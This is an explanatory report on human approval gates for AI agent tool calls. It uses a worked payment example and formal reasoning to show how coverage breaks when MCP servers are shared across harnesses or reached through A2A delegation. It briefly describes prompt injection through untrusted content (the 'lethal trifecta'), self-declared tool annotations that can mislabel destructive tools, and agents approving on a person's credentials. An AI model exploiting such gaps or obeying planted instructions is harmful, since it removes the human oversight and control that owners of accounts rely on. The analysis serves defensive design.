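# Human approval requirements across connected agent protocols

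## Tool approvals in agent harnesses and the protocols that share tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. The term has no settled definition. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. Those tools might search a database, send an email or move money. Many agent programs ask a person before using the riskier ones. An approval requirement is a rule that a given action may run only after an authorized person has approved it.

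Such a rule is easy enough to state for one program with one set of tools. Since late 2024, though, open protocols have let many programs use the same tool and let an agent in one company hand work to an agent in another. The person who wrote the approval rule may not know who else now uses the tool.

### From a model's output to an effect

A language model only produces output, usually text. It cannot open a network connection or debit an account. The software around it, called the harness, takes these actions by running the model's tool calls. The harness also passes the model its context and applies permission rules. Claude Code and Cursor, which programmers use to write and change code, are harnesses, and so is an expenses assistant that a company builds for its own staff.

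The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model may then output a tool call, which gives a tool's name and a value for each argument in a fixed format. The harness parses the call, checks it against its rules and, if they allow it, runs the tool's code. It adds the result to the model's context, and the model continues, perhaps with another call. One request can require many repetitions of this loop. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives the example of preparing someone for a meeting, which may take separate calls to a calendar, a chat service, an email account and a document store.

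Those calls only read data. Others have an effect, meaning they change something in the world, such as moving money out of an account. A payment call is only text until the harness runs it, so the harness must request any human approval after the model outputs the call and before running it.

*Permission and Trust Models*, notes on harness design by the developer waggertron, describes a policy layer that runs each tool call silently, prompts the user, or refuses the call. The notes recommend prompting the user when a call matches no rule, so that a newly added tool can't run silently by default. A matching deny rule should override everything else. The notes also warn against prompting on every call, because people tire of it.

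The gate is the component that holds a call until approval arrives and blocks it otherwise. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its cloud, includes working code for two gates. In one, for expenses, the program checks that the amount is above zero, posts a notice that it is waiting for approval and pauses. It can wait for months without keeping the agent running, but the example sets a limit of seven days. If no approval arrives by then, the program stops with an error and does not process the expense.

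Cloudflare's other gate is for agents whose model writes a short program that calls tools, instead of emitting calls one at a time. The example tool opens an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site. When the program reaches that call, the runtime records the method and its arguments and pauses before the tool executes. If a person approves, the runtime restarts the program from the top, replays logged results for the calls that had already finished, executes the approved call and continues. The developer turns this gate on in the agent's own code, with a few lines that copy the tool description supplied by GitHub's server and add a flag to the copy, leaving the server unchanged.

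### MCP, A2A, the Agent Client Protocol and bridges

In that example the tool belongs to one program and the harness to another, so something has to connect them. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of one of the protocols below, explains that N models and M services need N × M separate connectors without a shared standard, but only N + M with a shared standard. For five harnesses and ten services, that is fifteen pieces of software instead of fifty.

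Anthropic released a standard for this purpose, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. It has three parts. The host is the program the user runs, which here is the harness. The server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. The client connects the host to a server, and the host creates one client for each server. MCP's architecture document makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorization decisions. The full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the part it needs.

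Under the Model Context Protocol's tools specification, the client requests a list of tools and the server returns it. When the model emits a call, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns a result. The host can show a confirmation prompt before the client sends this request. The server can also reply with a request for more input before it finishes. One form of this is elicitation, in which the server asks the client to get input or confirmation from its user. The client then sends the call again with the answer attached. The protocol leaves the design of these interactions to developers. Since a July 2026 revision, the protocol has been stateless, meaning that every request carries whatever the server needs to process it, so any running copy of a server can take any request.

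A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. Rijo (2026) describes an exchange in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. An agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that lists the agent's skills, address and accepted authentication methods. Another agent, the client, fetches the card and sends a message. It gets back either an immediate answer or a task with an identifier. The task moves through defined states such as "working", "completed" and "failed". Two other states pause the task until the client supplies more information or credentials, and a request for approval in the middle of a job would use one of these pauses.

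Delegating a task in this way gives up more control than a tool call does. An MCP client chooses the tool and its arguments, whereas an A2A client describes the task and leaves the remote agent's side to decide how to do it. According to *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), the client is not given the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan, and the remote agent will itself call MCP servers to do the work. Identity is also a problem because, as Lotfi and colleagues point out, authentication in A2A goes hop by hop, so each party checks only the party it deals with directly.

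The Agent Client Protocol covers only the connection between a code editor and a coding agent. In the protocol's *Communication Model*, the editor is the client and the agent typically runs as its subprocess. The editor sends the user's instructions, and the agent streams back its progress. When a tool call needs permission, the agent sends a request to the editor, which prompts the user. Pydantic's *ACP (Agent Client Protocol)* documents a version for a Python library used to build agents, in which allowing the call resumes the run and rejecting it blocks the call. According to the protocol's announcements, its lead maintainers come from Zed and JetBrains, which both make code editors. The protocol is unrelated to IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which has the same initials and merged into A2A in August 2025.

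"Client" therefore means something different in each protocol, which is a steady source of confusion:

| Protocol | The client | The other end | What crosses the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | A component inside the host program | A server that offers tools | Tool calls and their results |
| A2A | The agent that delegates | A remote agent, opaque to the client | Tasks, messages and finished work |
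| Agent Client Protocol | The code editor in front of the user | A coding agent | Instructions, progress updates and permission requests |

Developers have quickly adopted the two larger protocols, MCP and A2A. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that it is used in production in financial services and other fields.

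Connections can also run in series through a bridge, which is any gateway, proxy or agent that receives a request over one connection and passes it on over another. McpMux's *MCP Server Registry & Marketplace* offers a simple bridge, a small program that runs on the user's computer. Cursor, Claude Desktop, VS Code and other programs connect to it, and it connects to all of the user's MCP servers and holds their credentials. When a user adds a server, every connected program can use its tools immediately, even if the user installed them for only one program. This setup avoids much of the copying of passwords between configuration files.

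A whole agent can be a bridge too. *One Agent, Every Channel* (Smith, 2026) describes an addition to Microsoft's agent framework that lets a developer build an agent once and offer it on the messaging service Telegram, to other agents over A2A, and as a tool inside other systems over MCP. An agent that receives a task over A2A and calls an MCP server to complete it is also a bridge, although its builders probably wouldn't call it one.

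### One payment tool, three arrangements

Suppose a finance team runs a harness with a tool called send_payment(payee, amount). An MCP server provides the tool and has access to the company's bank account. The team has set a rule in the harness that requires the treasurer's approval for payments above $1,000.

A clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier's March invoice. The model reads the invoice and emits a call to send_payment with the supplier's name and the amount, 4,200 dollars. Because the amount is over the 1,000-dollar threshold, the harness holds the call and shows the treasurer the payee and the amount. If the treasurer approves, the harness's MCP client sends the call to the payment server, which instructs the bank to pay. If the treasurer refuses, the harness sends nothing to the server and returns the refusal to the model. For a 300-dollar invoice, the harness sends the call without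 asking for approval. The treasurer's click is a valid approval only if several conditions hold, including that the right person clicked and that the payment made is the one shown on the screen. For now, this example assumes that all of them hold inside this harness.

In the first arrangement, only this harness reaches the payment server. The harness might start the server as a process on the same machine, or the server might accept a single credential that only the harness holds. There is one host, one client and one server, and one company runs them all.

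In the second, a coding assistant connects to the same MCP server. A developer who maintains the team's invoice scripts wants the assistant to look up past payments, but the server that provides the lookup tool also provides send_payment. The assistant is a separate host with its own permission settings, and its approval prompts go to the developer. Software Mansion notes in a guide to programming with agents that users can usually turn off all of a coding harness's protections.

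It is common for several harnesses to share one server. The analytics company PostHog publishes the traffic to its own MCP server on a page called *MCP leaderboard*, which had fifteen entries for harnesses in one week of October 2026. Claude Code had the largest share, at 32.0 per cent, while Cursor had 10.0 per cent and custom code written by customers had 3.5 per cent. A server's operator may know little about its callers. PostHog also tracks which model is behind each call, but for 70.8 per cent of calls its only evidence is the agent's own report, and for 23.9 per cent there is no report.

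The third arrangement involves other companies. Travel is a common example in writing on agent communication. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin et al., 2025) opens with a user who gives a trip to one agent, which then deals with the agents of hotel and train companies. In our example, the finance team's company has agreed to pay for a trip by a contractor employed at another firm. The contractor asks an assistant at that firm to arrange the trip. The assistant finds the card of a travel agent (an AI agent run by a booking company) and delegates the trip to it over A2A. The travel agent chooses a hotel that costs 1,850 dollars. Using its credential for the finance team's payment server, it calls send_payment over MCP with the hotel as payee.

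The travel agent connects the contractor's assistant to the payment server. The assistant gets a task identifier and a series of states. The server gets a tool call from the travel agent, and whether that call identifies the contractor depends on what the booking company built. Engineers at the data company Eon describe a version of this problem in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. When one agent passed a question to another without the name of the person asking, the second agent answered under a service identity, meaning a program's account rather than a person's. Eon fixed this by putting the user's identity in the identifier that A2A uses to group messages into a conversation. The engineers write that this works because Eon owns both ends. In the contractor's case, neither the contractor's firm nor the booking company owns both.

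The treasurer relies on a rule that no payment above 1,000 dollars is made without the treasurer's approval. The rule applies to every payment from the bank account, whichever program made the call. In which of the three arrangements does it hold?

The sentence might be true of every payment so far without anyone being able to confirm it. The treasurer has the prompts that arrived, the payment server's operator has a log of calls, and the contractor's firm has a task marked "completed".

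## What an approval requirement guarantees and what it assumes

The treasurer's rule holds in the first arrangement, where only one harness reaches the payment server, but nothing guarantees it in the other two. Showing this requires a more exact version of the rule, because "No payment above 1,000 dollars without the treasurer's approval" does not specify what the treasurer must have seen, how recent the approval must be, or whether one approval can cover two payments.

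### Six conditions

An approval requirement does what its author wants only if six conditions hold. This working definition draws on older ideas from computer security and payment law. Any one condition can fail while the other five hold, as variations on the clerk's $4,200 invoice show.

Coverage means that every execution of the action passes through the gate. Suppose the treasurer approves a payment, but the harness crashes before it sends the call. A developer finds the approval in the log and sends the same payment from the coding assistant. The supplier receives the right sum once, with the treasurer's agreement, but the developer's call bypassed the gate, and only the developer's care made it match the approval.

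The approval must also come from an entitled approver, a person with authority over that action. If the prompt appears on the clerk's screen and the clerk clicks yes, the gate correctly holds the payment but then releases it without an entitled approver's consent. The clerk may well understand the invoice better than the treasurer does, but the company gave the clerk no authority above 1,000 dollars.

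Match means that the harness executes the action the person approved, with the arguments they approved. A harness fails this condition if it rereads the invoice after the person clicks to approve, finds a late fee, and sends 4,350 dollars instead of the approved amount.

An approval is fresh if it has not expired and no earlier execution has used it. In a typical failure, the payment server responds slowly, the harness treats the call as lost and resends it under the same approval, and the supplier receives two payments totaling 8,400 dollars.

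Comprehension means that the prompt shows the approver enough, in a usable form, to judge the action. Suppose a payment prompt gives the supplier as "V-20817", and the treasurer, who knows suppliers by name, clicks yes anyway. Although the payment is correct, it has gone through without anyone with authority judging it.

A refusal is effective if it leaves the world outside the harness, such as balances, bookings and messages to suppliers, as if nobody had made the request. Suppose the harness reserves 4,200 dollars in the account before it prompts the treasurer, to make sure the money will be there. If the treasurer refuses but the reservation stays in place for five days and a tax payment bounces, the refusal was not effective. The harness should still log the refusal and must tell the model about it.

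### Authentication, authorization and consent to connect

Several other checks look like approval and use the same buttons. The 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the standard definitions of two of them. It defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to something. A principal is the unit of accountability in the system, such as a user account.

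When the payment server checks the harness's credential, it authenticates the harness. If the server's settings let the holder of that credential call send_payment, someone has authorized the harness to pay. Both can happen without anyone looking at the March invoice. The tutorial's glossary also defines an earlier idea that is closer to the approval requirement, the "prescript". This is a rule that a user must follow before getting access, and it gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

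Consent to connect a tool is closer to authorization than to approval. A user gives it once, when adding the payment server to a harness. The invoice may not exist yet at that point, so the consent can't specify a payee or an amount. It typically lasts until someone withdraws it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) governs "strong customer authentication", the checks that payment firms run on a customer who pays online. The chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires "dynamic linking", which ties the authentication to the payment being approved. The firm must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the payer's authentication code must be specific to both. The firm may accept only a code that corresponds to the original amount and payee, so a code for 4,200 dollars cannot be used for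 a payment of 4,350. In this report's terms, the awareness rule is about comprehension and the code enforces match.

### Where coverage comes from

Coverage has the longest history of the six conditions. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) was a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could safely share a computer. Its central idea was the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a running program makes to data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is allowed to do. Anderson required the mechanism that implements it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test.

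Saltzer and Schroeder called the second requirement complete mediation: the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. They applied it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The crashed payment above is a failure during recovery. They also advised designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

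An approval gate is a reference monitor that consults a person, so it has to meet Anderson's demanding requirements. A coding harness whose user can switch off its protections isn't tamper-proof, at least against that user. The requirement that the monitor be small is subtler. Anderson complained that operating systems ran to more than 100,000 instructions, with so much of the code fully privileged that nobody could validate it. A gate's code may be short, but to show that the gate covers every route, someone has to examine everything that can reach the bank account. Schneider makes the same point in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) about a rule against sending messages. There may be many ways to send one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the rule has to identify them all.

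### The first four conditions as a formula

Coverage, entitled approver, match and freshness fit into one formula. It applies to a trace, the ordered list of events in one run of a system. Write e(i) for the event in position i and t(i) for its time. Two sorts of event matter:

- approve(u, a, p): person u approves action a with arguments p
- exec(a, p): action a takes effect with arguments p

Let Ent(a, p) be the set of people entitled to approve that action with those arguments, and let T be the time for which an approval stays valid. For every action that the rule covers, here payments above 1,000 dollars, the formula requires:

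> For every i with e(i) = exec(a, p), there is some j < i such that
>
> e(j) = approve(u, a, p), with u in Ent(a, p);
>
> t(i) − t(j) ≤ T; and
>
> no execution before position i has used the approval at j.

If several approvals fit an execution, the execution uses the oldest. In the formula, "for every i" expresses coverage, Ent the entitled approver, the repeated (a, p) match, and the last two lines freshness. The formula is slightly weaker than coverage, since the developer's payment after the crash satisfies the formula but not coverage. Coverage makes the formula true of every run, including runs in which nobody is careful.

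In the duplicated payment example, suppose T is one hour. The treasurer approves at 10:00, the first payment executes at 10:01, and the repeat executes at 10:02. The first payment uses up the 10:00 approval, so the repeat has none, and the formula is false from 10:02 onward. If the treasurer notices and approves the second payment at 10:05, the formula stays false, because the approval had to come before the payment.

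This is what makes a property a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of infinite traces, extending any run that ends by repeating its final state forever. A property P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace in P. Informally, every violation involves a "bad thing" that happens at an identifiable point and can't be remedied afterwards.

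The approval formula fits the definition. Any trace that violates it has a first execution without a valid, unused approval, at some position i. Whether that execution has such an approval depends only on the events up to i, so every continuation of those events also violates the formula. Alpern and Schneider wrote about concurrent programs, so the application to approvals is an inference from their definition.

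Schneider's paper shows that a mechanism that watches a system's steps and stops the system before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties. A gate is such a mechanism, so it could not enforce the formula if the formula were not a safety property. Schneider describes these mechanisms as automata. The automaton for approvals keeps a list of unused approvals. It adds an entry when an entitled person approves, deletes entries older than T, and removes one for each payment. It blocks any payment that has no entry on the list.

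A gate can enforce the expiry of an approval, because it can always block a late payment, but it can't enforce a rule that the treasurer must answer within an hour. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One of its examples is a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by blocking logins, just as the gate blocks late payments. A monitor can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because it can't stop the clock, and the same applies to the treasurer's deadline.

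A gate that blocks every payment satisfies the formula, and so does a payment system that is switched off. The requirement that approved payments eventually get made is what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property, and someone has to specify and test it separately.

### Comprehension and refusal

The formula doesn't cover whether the approver understood the request, because the trace doesn't show it. The event approve(treasurer, send_payment, (V-20817, 4,200)) is the same whether the treasurer recognised the supplier or clicked out of habit. A system could add an event that records the text on the screen, and an auditor could then check that the text named the payee and the amount. This is worth doing, although it would record only what the treasurer could have read.

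For a different reason, effective refusal cannot be checked from a single trace. In the run with the reserved 4,200 dollars, the trace contains a reservation, a refusal and later a bounced tax payment. Showing that the refused request caused the payment to bounce requires a second run, identical except that the clerk never makes the request, in which the payment goes through.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory of requirements that apply to a system's whole set of traces. Access control can be checked one trace at a time, so it does not need this theory. Noninterference, the property that one party's actions make no difference to what another party can observe, does need it, because the test is to delete the first party's commands from a trace and compare the result with the original. Effective refusal needs it too, because its test makes the same kind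 of comparison after deleting the refused request. In the logic developed in *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013), the formula for access control begins "for all paths", while the formula for a close relative of noninterference begins "for all paths, there exists another path".

So no gate can enforce exactly this condition by watching one run. Schneider mentions enforcing a stricter safety property that implies the desired one, as information-flow monitors already do. For payments, the stricter rule could be that the harness causes no effect outside itself on behalf of a request until the approval arrives. An early reservation breaks that rule at an identifiable point, so a gate can block it. But without a reservation, the money may no longer be available when the treasurer approves the payment.

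### What one harness can guarantee

Two statements about the finance team's system are easy to confuse:

- H: every large payment call that this harness issues has a fresh, matching approval from an entitled person, and no two calls share one.
- G: every execution of a large payment has such an approval, and no two executions share one.

The treasurer wants G. The harness's builders can write and test code for H. To get from one to the other they need an assumption, A: the payment server executes a large payment only in response to a call from this harness, at most once per call, and with the arguments in the call. (Ignore the short delay between call and execution, which a slightly shorter T can absorb.)

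By A, every execution of a large payment was caused by a call from this harness with the same payee and amount. By H, an entitled person had approved that payee and amount, and the approval was still fresh. By A, any two executions came from different calls, and by H, those calls had different approvals. So every execution has its own approval, which is G.

The second arrangement adds the coding assistant. At 11:00 it issues a call to pay a hosting company 2,600 dollars, and the server executes it. The trace contains no approval, so G is false. The finance team's harness issued no calls in this run, so H is true. A failed even though the harness did not change. The harness still passes all its tests, and its log shows no violations.

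The third arrangement fails in the same way when the travel agent pays the hotel 1,850 dollars. Here, though, the finance team would have a harder time finding out about a system outside the company than about a coding assistant inside it.

Adding a gate in the assistant would not enforce G. The assistant's prompts go to the developer, so the developer would approve the assistant's payments and the treasurer would approve the harness's. Schneider shows that monitors working in tandem enforce the conjunction of their separate policies. Here, that conjunction requires the treasurer to approve the harness's calls and the developer to approve the assistant's, which differs from G because the developer isn't entitled to approve large payments.

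Better code in the harness can't close the gap either. Under Basin and colleagues' definition, a monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation occurs at an action the monitor can prevent. The finance team's gate can't prevent another client's payment. At best, it could observe the payment and raise an alarm afterwards, but an ordinary harness wouldn't detect the payment at all. G is therefore not enforceable at that gate, although it is a safety property and a gate in a better position might enforce it.

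In 1972, the Air Force was under growing pressure to link separate computers into networks. Anderson's study that year warned that the apparently safe interaction between the machines would hide the danger.

### Assumptions about everything else

*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) uses a standard computer science form for a guarantee that depends on the environment. It specifies a component as E ⇒ M, meaning that the component guarantees M if its environment satisfies E. A run meets the specification if M holds or E fails. For the finance team's harness, E is the assumption A and M is the guarantee G.

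Abadi and Lamport stress that E is an assumption and doesn't constrain the environment. In their keyboard example, a designer may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but the system can't control the user's fingers. The same is true of a harness whose documentation assumes that the harness is the only client. When the coding assistant connects, E becomes false, so E ⇒ M stays true and the harness still meets its specification, even though the company has lost control of its payments. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, observe that no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. Here the environment isn't hostile, since the developer only wanted to look up some old invoices.

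*Conjoining Specifications* later described a flaw in the plain implication E ⇒ M. A component can break its guarantee M first and be excused when the environment breaks the assumption E later. For example, a harness that made an unapproved payment on Monday would meet its specification if a second client, which E rules out, connected on Friday. The paper's replacement requires M to stay true for at least one step longer than E.

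To combine components, Abadi and Lamport use what they call the Composition Principle. It has three conditions:

1. The guarantees of the components together imply the guarantee wanted for the whole system.
2. Each component's assumption follows from the guarantees of the components and whatever the whole system assumes about its own surroundings.
3. Each component meets its own specification.

In the first arrangement, the payment server can guarantee that it accepts only the harness's credential and executes each call once, unaltered. These guarantees imply A, so G follows. In the second arrangement, the server also accepts another credential, so no component's guarantee implies A, and condition 2 fails even if neither program contains a mistake.

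The principle is valid for safety properties under suitable conditions, even though each component's guarantee may rest on the other's. Abadi and Lamport show when this mutual dependence is harmless. Suppose one circuit never sends a 1 as long as it never receives a 2, and another never sends a 2 as long as it never receives a 1. If the two are connected, neither signal ever appears, because neither circuit can be the first to send one. The argument fails if "never" is changed to "eventually", because each circuit can then wait forever for the other's signal. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) still describe mutually dependent assumptions as a known source of unsoundness.

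Approval requirements can become circular in a way that guarantees nothing. In the Model Context Protocol, the host can prompt the user before it sends a call, and the server can ask for confirmation through elicitation. Suppose the host's builders assume that the server makes sure every large payment has an approval, while the server's builders assume that the host does. Write P for "every large payment has an approval". Each team then guarantees P only on the assumption that P holds, so its specification is P ⇒ P. Any software satisfies that specification, including a host and a server that never ask for approval.

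The corrected form requires each program's guarantee to hold one step longer than its assumption. At the first unapproved payment, both fail in the same step, so neither program meets its specification. Abadi and Lamport don't discuss approvals, and this is an inference from their condition. It suggests a practical test for anyone connecting two systems, which is whether at least one component guarantees that it will ask for approval regardless of what the other checks.

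These specifications describe one trace at a time, so they need a further extension to cover effective refusal. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) provides a version of assume-guarantee reasoning for properties that compare traces. Its running example is keeping a secret input from affecting a public output, which is similar in form to keeping a refused request from affecting an account.

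### Hard cases

Real approval screens offer more than yes and no, and some of their options strain the definition.

The most common case is a standing approval. The treasurer ticks "always allow" for a supplier, up to 5,000 dollars a payment, until the end of the quarter. Later payments have no approval of their own, so they don't satisfy the formula. The treasurer agreed to a category of payments before seeing any of them, which is an authorization in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. It should be modeled as a temporary change to the rule, so that these payments no longer need approval. The treasurer needs authority to make that change, which is different from authority to approve a payment.

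A company could instead widen the formula so that one approval covers a set of arguments, with a cap on the number of payments or their total. This is still a safety property, since a payment outside the set or over the cap violates it at an identifiable point. But the approval is harder to understand, because the treasurer has to judge every payment the set allows, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

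A batch approval can meet all four conditions in the formula. If the treasurer approves forty listed invoices with one click, the system can record forty approvals, each for one payee and amount and each valid for one payment. Meeting the conditions doesn't establish that anyone can judge forty payments at a glance, a problem payment regulators have also encountered. For batches, the European rule ties the authentication code to the total amount and the specified payees. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* includes a question about whether the payer must be made aware of every payee in the batch.

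The batch rule also requires a looser match than the formula does. Suppose a batch contains 4,200 dollars for one supplier and 1,300 for another, and a software fault swaps the two amounts. The total and the payees are unchanged, so a code tied only to those would still match. The formula compares each payee with its own amount, so it rejects both payments if the swap comes after the approval.

Whether an edit preserves match depends on whether it comes before or after the approval. If the treasurer changes 4,200 to 4,100 in the prompt and then clicks yes, the approval is for 4,100 and match holds. Match fails if the clerk makes the same correction after the click, even though the company pays less. Exempting harmless changes would mean relying on software to identify them, and even a smaller payment might settle the wrong invoice or trigger a penalty for underpayment. A company that wants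 some leeway can write it into the approval itself, as "up to 4,200 dollars", where the treasurer can see it.

Arguments can also stay the same while their meaning changes. Our example tool takes a payee's name, and the server looks up the bank account. If someone updates the supplier's account details between the approval and the payment, the arguments still match in the formula, but the money goes to an account the treasurer never considered. The arguments in the formula have to include whatever determines the effect, in this case the account number.

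The last case is approval by a software delegate, such as a personal agent that answers approval prompts for the treasurer. If the agent only relays the treasurer's own click, the treasurer has approved the payment. If it applies fixed limits that the treasurer set, this is a standing approval. If a language model reads each invoice and decides, no person has approved the payment, so the entitled approver condition fails. Such a check might catch more bad invoices than the treasurer would, and a company could reasonably choose it instead of human approval.

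The log may not show the change, because an agent that signs in with the treasurer's credentials produces the same event as the treasurer would, approve(treasurer, a, p). Authentication establishes which account answered the prompt, but the formula depends on which person did.

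## What MCP, A2A and the Agent Client Protocol say about approval

A shared tool keeps its approval requirement only if at least one program is guaranteed to ask for approval, whatever the programs around it do. A protocol could require one end of the connection to ask, but none of these three does. MCP recommends that the host ask and also lets the server ask. A2A lets a remote agent pause a task for approval. The Agent Client Protocol lets the agent choose whether to ask, but requires it to obey a refusal.

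All three specifications use capitalised keywords to show how binding their rules are. By convention, MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer can set aside for good reason, and MAY marks an option. A program that ignores a SHOULD can still connect, and the program at the other end may not detect this.

### What MCP asks of the host

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page, in the revision of 28 July 2026, has these rules that bear on approval:

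| Who has the duty | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | A person can always deny a tool call | SHOULD |
| Applications | Show which tools the model can use, indicate when one runs, and present confirmation prompts | SHOULD |
| Clients | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | SHOULD |
| Clients | Show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call | SHOULD |
| Clients | Log tool use | SHOULD |
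| Servers | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs | MUST |

Every rule here that involves a person is a SHOULD, so a payment server that does the four things in the last row and then pays without asking anyone complies fully. According to the page, the protocol also doesn't mandate any particular way for users to interact with tools.

Even if every client followed the page completely, the treasurer would not get what the treasurer wants. The page does not define a sensitive operation, so the 1,000-dollar threshold exists only in the finance team's harness. A client should also direct its request for approval to its own user, and the coding assistant's user is the developer.

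The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), recommends a human in the loop in the same terms, and so does the protocol's current draft. The July revision changed much of how messages travel but made these rules neither stronger nor weaker.

Changing the SHOULD to a MUST would probably help less than it seems. Some harnesses run unattended overnight, and their builders would either break the rule or stop using the protocol. The server also has no access to the host's screen, so it couldn't check whether a client complied. It may not even be able to identify the harness, because the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* states only that clients SHOULD identify themselves on each request.

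The server can check a credential. A server MAY return a different list of tools depending on the authorization that comes with the request, so the payment server could offer the coding assistant the lookup tool and leave out send_payment. This is authorization and involves no approval, but it would be a sensible first step for the finance team.

### Tool annotations

A client that means to confirm only sensitive operations has to find out which ones they are. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach annotations to a tool, which are optional statements about how it behaves. Apart from a display title there are four, each true or false:

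| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Scrutinise the output for untrusted content |

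By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations makes changes, perhaps destructive ones, is unsafe to repeat, and interacts with outside systems. These defaults are about right for send_payment. The idempotentHint default even gives clients a reason to avoid the resent call that cost the finance team 8,400 dollars in the earlier example. But the maintainers report in a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

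The specification does require, with a MUST, that clients treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is because servers write their own annotations, so a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. During the maintainers' review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

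Clients also decide which servers to trust. According to the post, most treat a server as trusted once it is installed. A user's consent to connect a server can then determine which later calls run without a prompt.

The maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision and should stay useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which enforce something. They argue that a proposed annotation that is useful only when true is a contract and belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. An approval requirement is a contract by this test, because the treasurer gains nothing from a rule that clients may ignore. None of the four hints means "a person must approve this call". The finance team could put a private field with that meaning in the tool's metadata, but according to the post, off-the-shelf clients won't read a key they don't recognize.

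The post's other main argument is that a tool's risk depends on the session, so a tool for searching email may be harmless in one session and dangerous in another. It cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages out. An agent with all three is open to data theft, because an attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so no single server can tell whether all three capabilities are present.

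This argument is convincing for leaks, and it means that a mail server can't determine on its own when its search tool needs an approval prompt. It is weaker for payments. An unapproved payment of $4,200 leaves the account whichever other tools are in the session, so the payment server can require approval without information about those tools.

In March 2026, five proposals for further annotations or closely related features were open, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote. The maintainers say some enterprise users want a much richer vocabulary, while some developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox. At that time, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts.

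### A confirmation from the server, message by message

Suppose the finance team moves its check into the payment server. Until July 2026, a server that needed an answer in the middle of a call would open its own request to the client and keep the original call waiting. Now it ends the call with a question, and the client calls again with the answer. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the clerk's invoice would go like this:

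1. The client sends a `tools/call` request for send_payment with the payee and 4,200 dollars. Metadata in the request declares that the client supports elicitation.
2. The server doesn't pay yet. It returns a result of type `input_required`, which contains an elicitation labelled "confirm", with a message to display and a yes-or-no field. The result also contains `requestState`, a string in which the server has packed whatever it needs to resume the job. The first request is now over.
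3. The client shows the question to its user, who can accept, decline or cancel.
4. The client sends a second `tools/call` request, with a new request number and the same arguments. It adds the answer under `inputResponses` and returns `requestState` exactly as it received it.
5. The server checks both, pays, and returns a result of type `complete`. It could also ask another question.

The whole of what the server learns about the approval is this:

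```json
"inputResponses": {
  "confirm": { "action": "accept", "content": { "approved": true } }
}
```

In the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, "accept" means that the user submitted the form. The user may have entered "no" in it, so the server has to read both the "accept" and the answer in the form. Clients that support default values SHOULD fill them in beforehand, so a developer who sets the default to "yes" gives the approver a form that is already answered.

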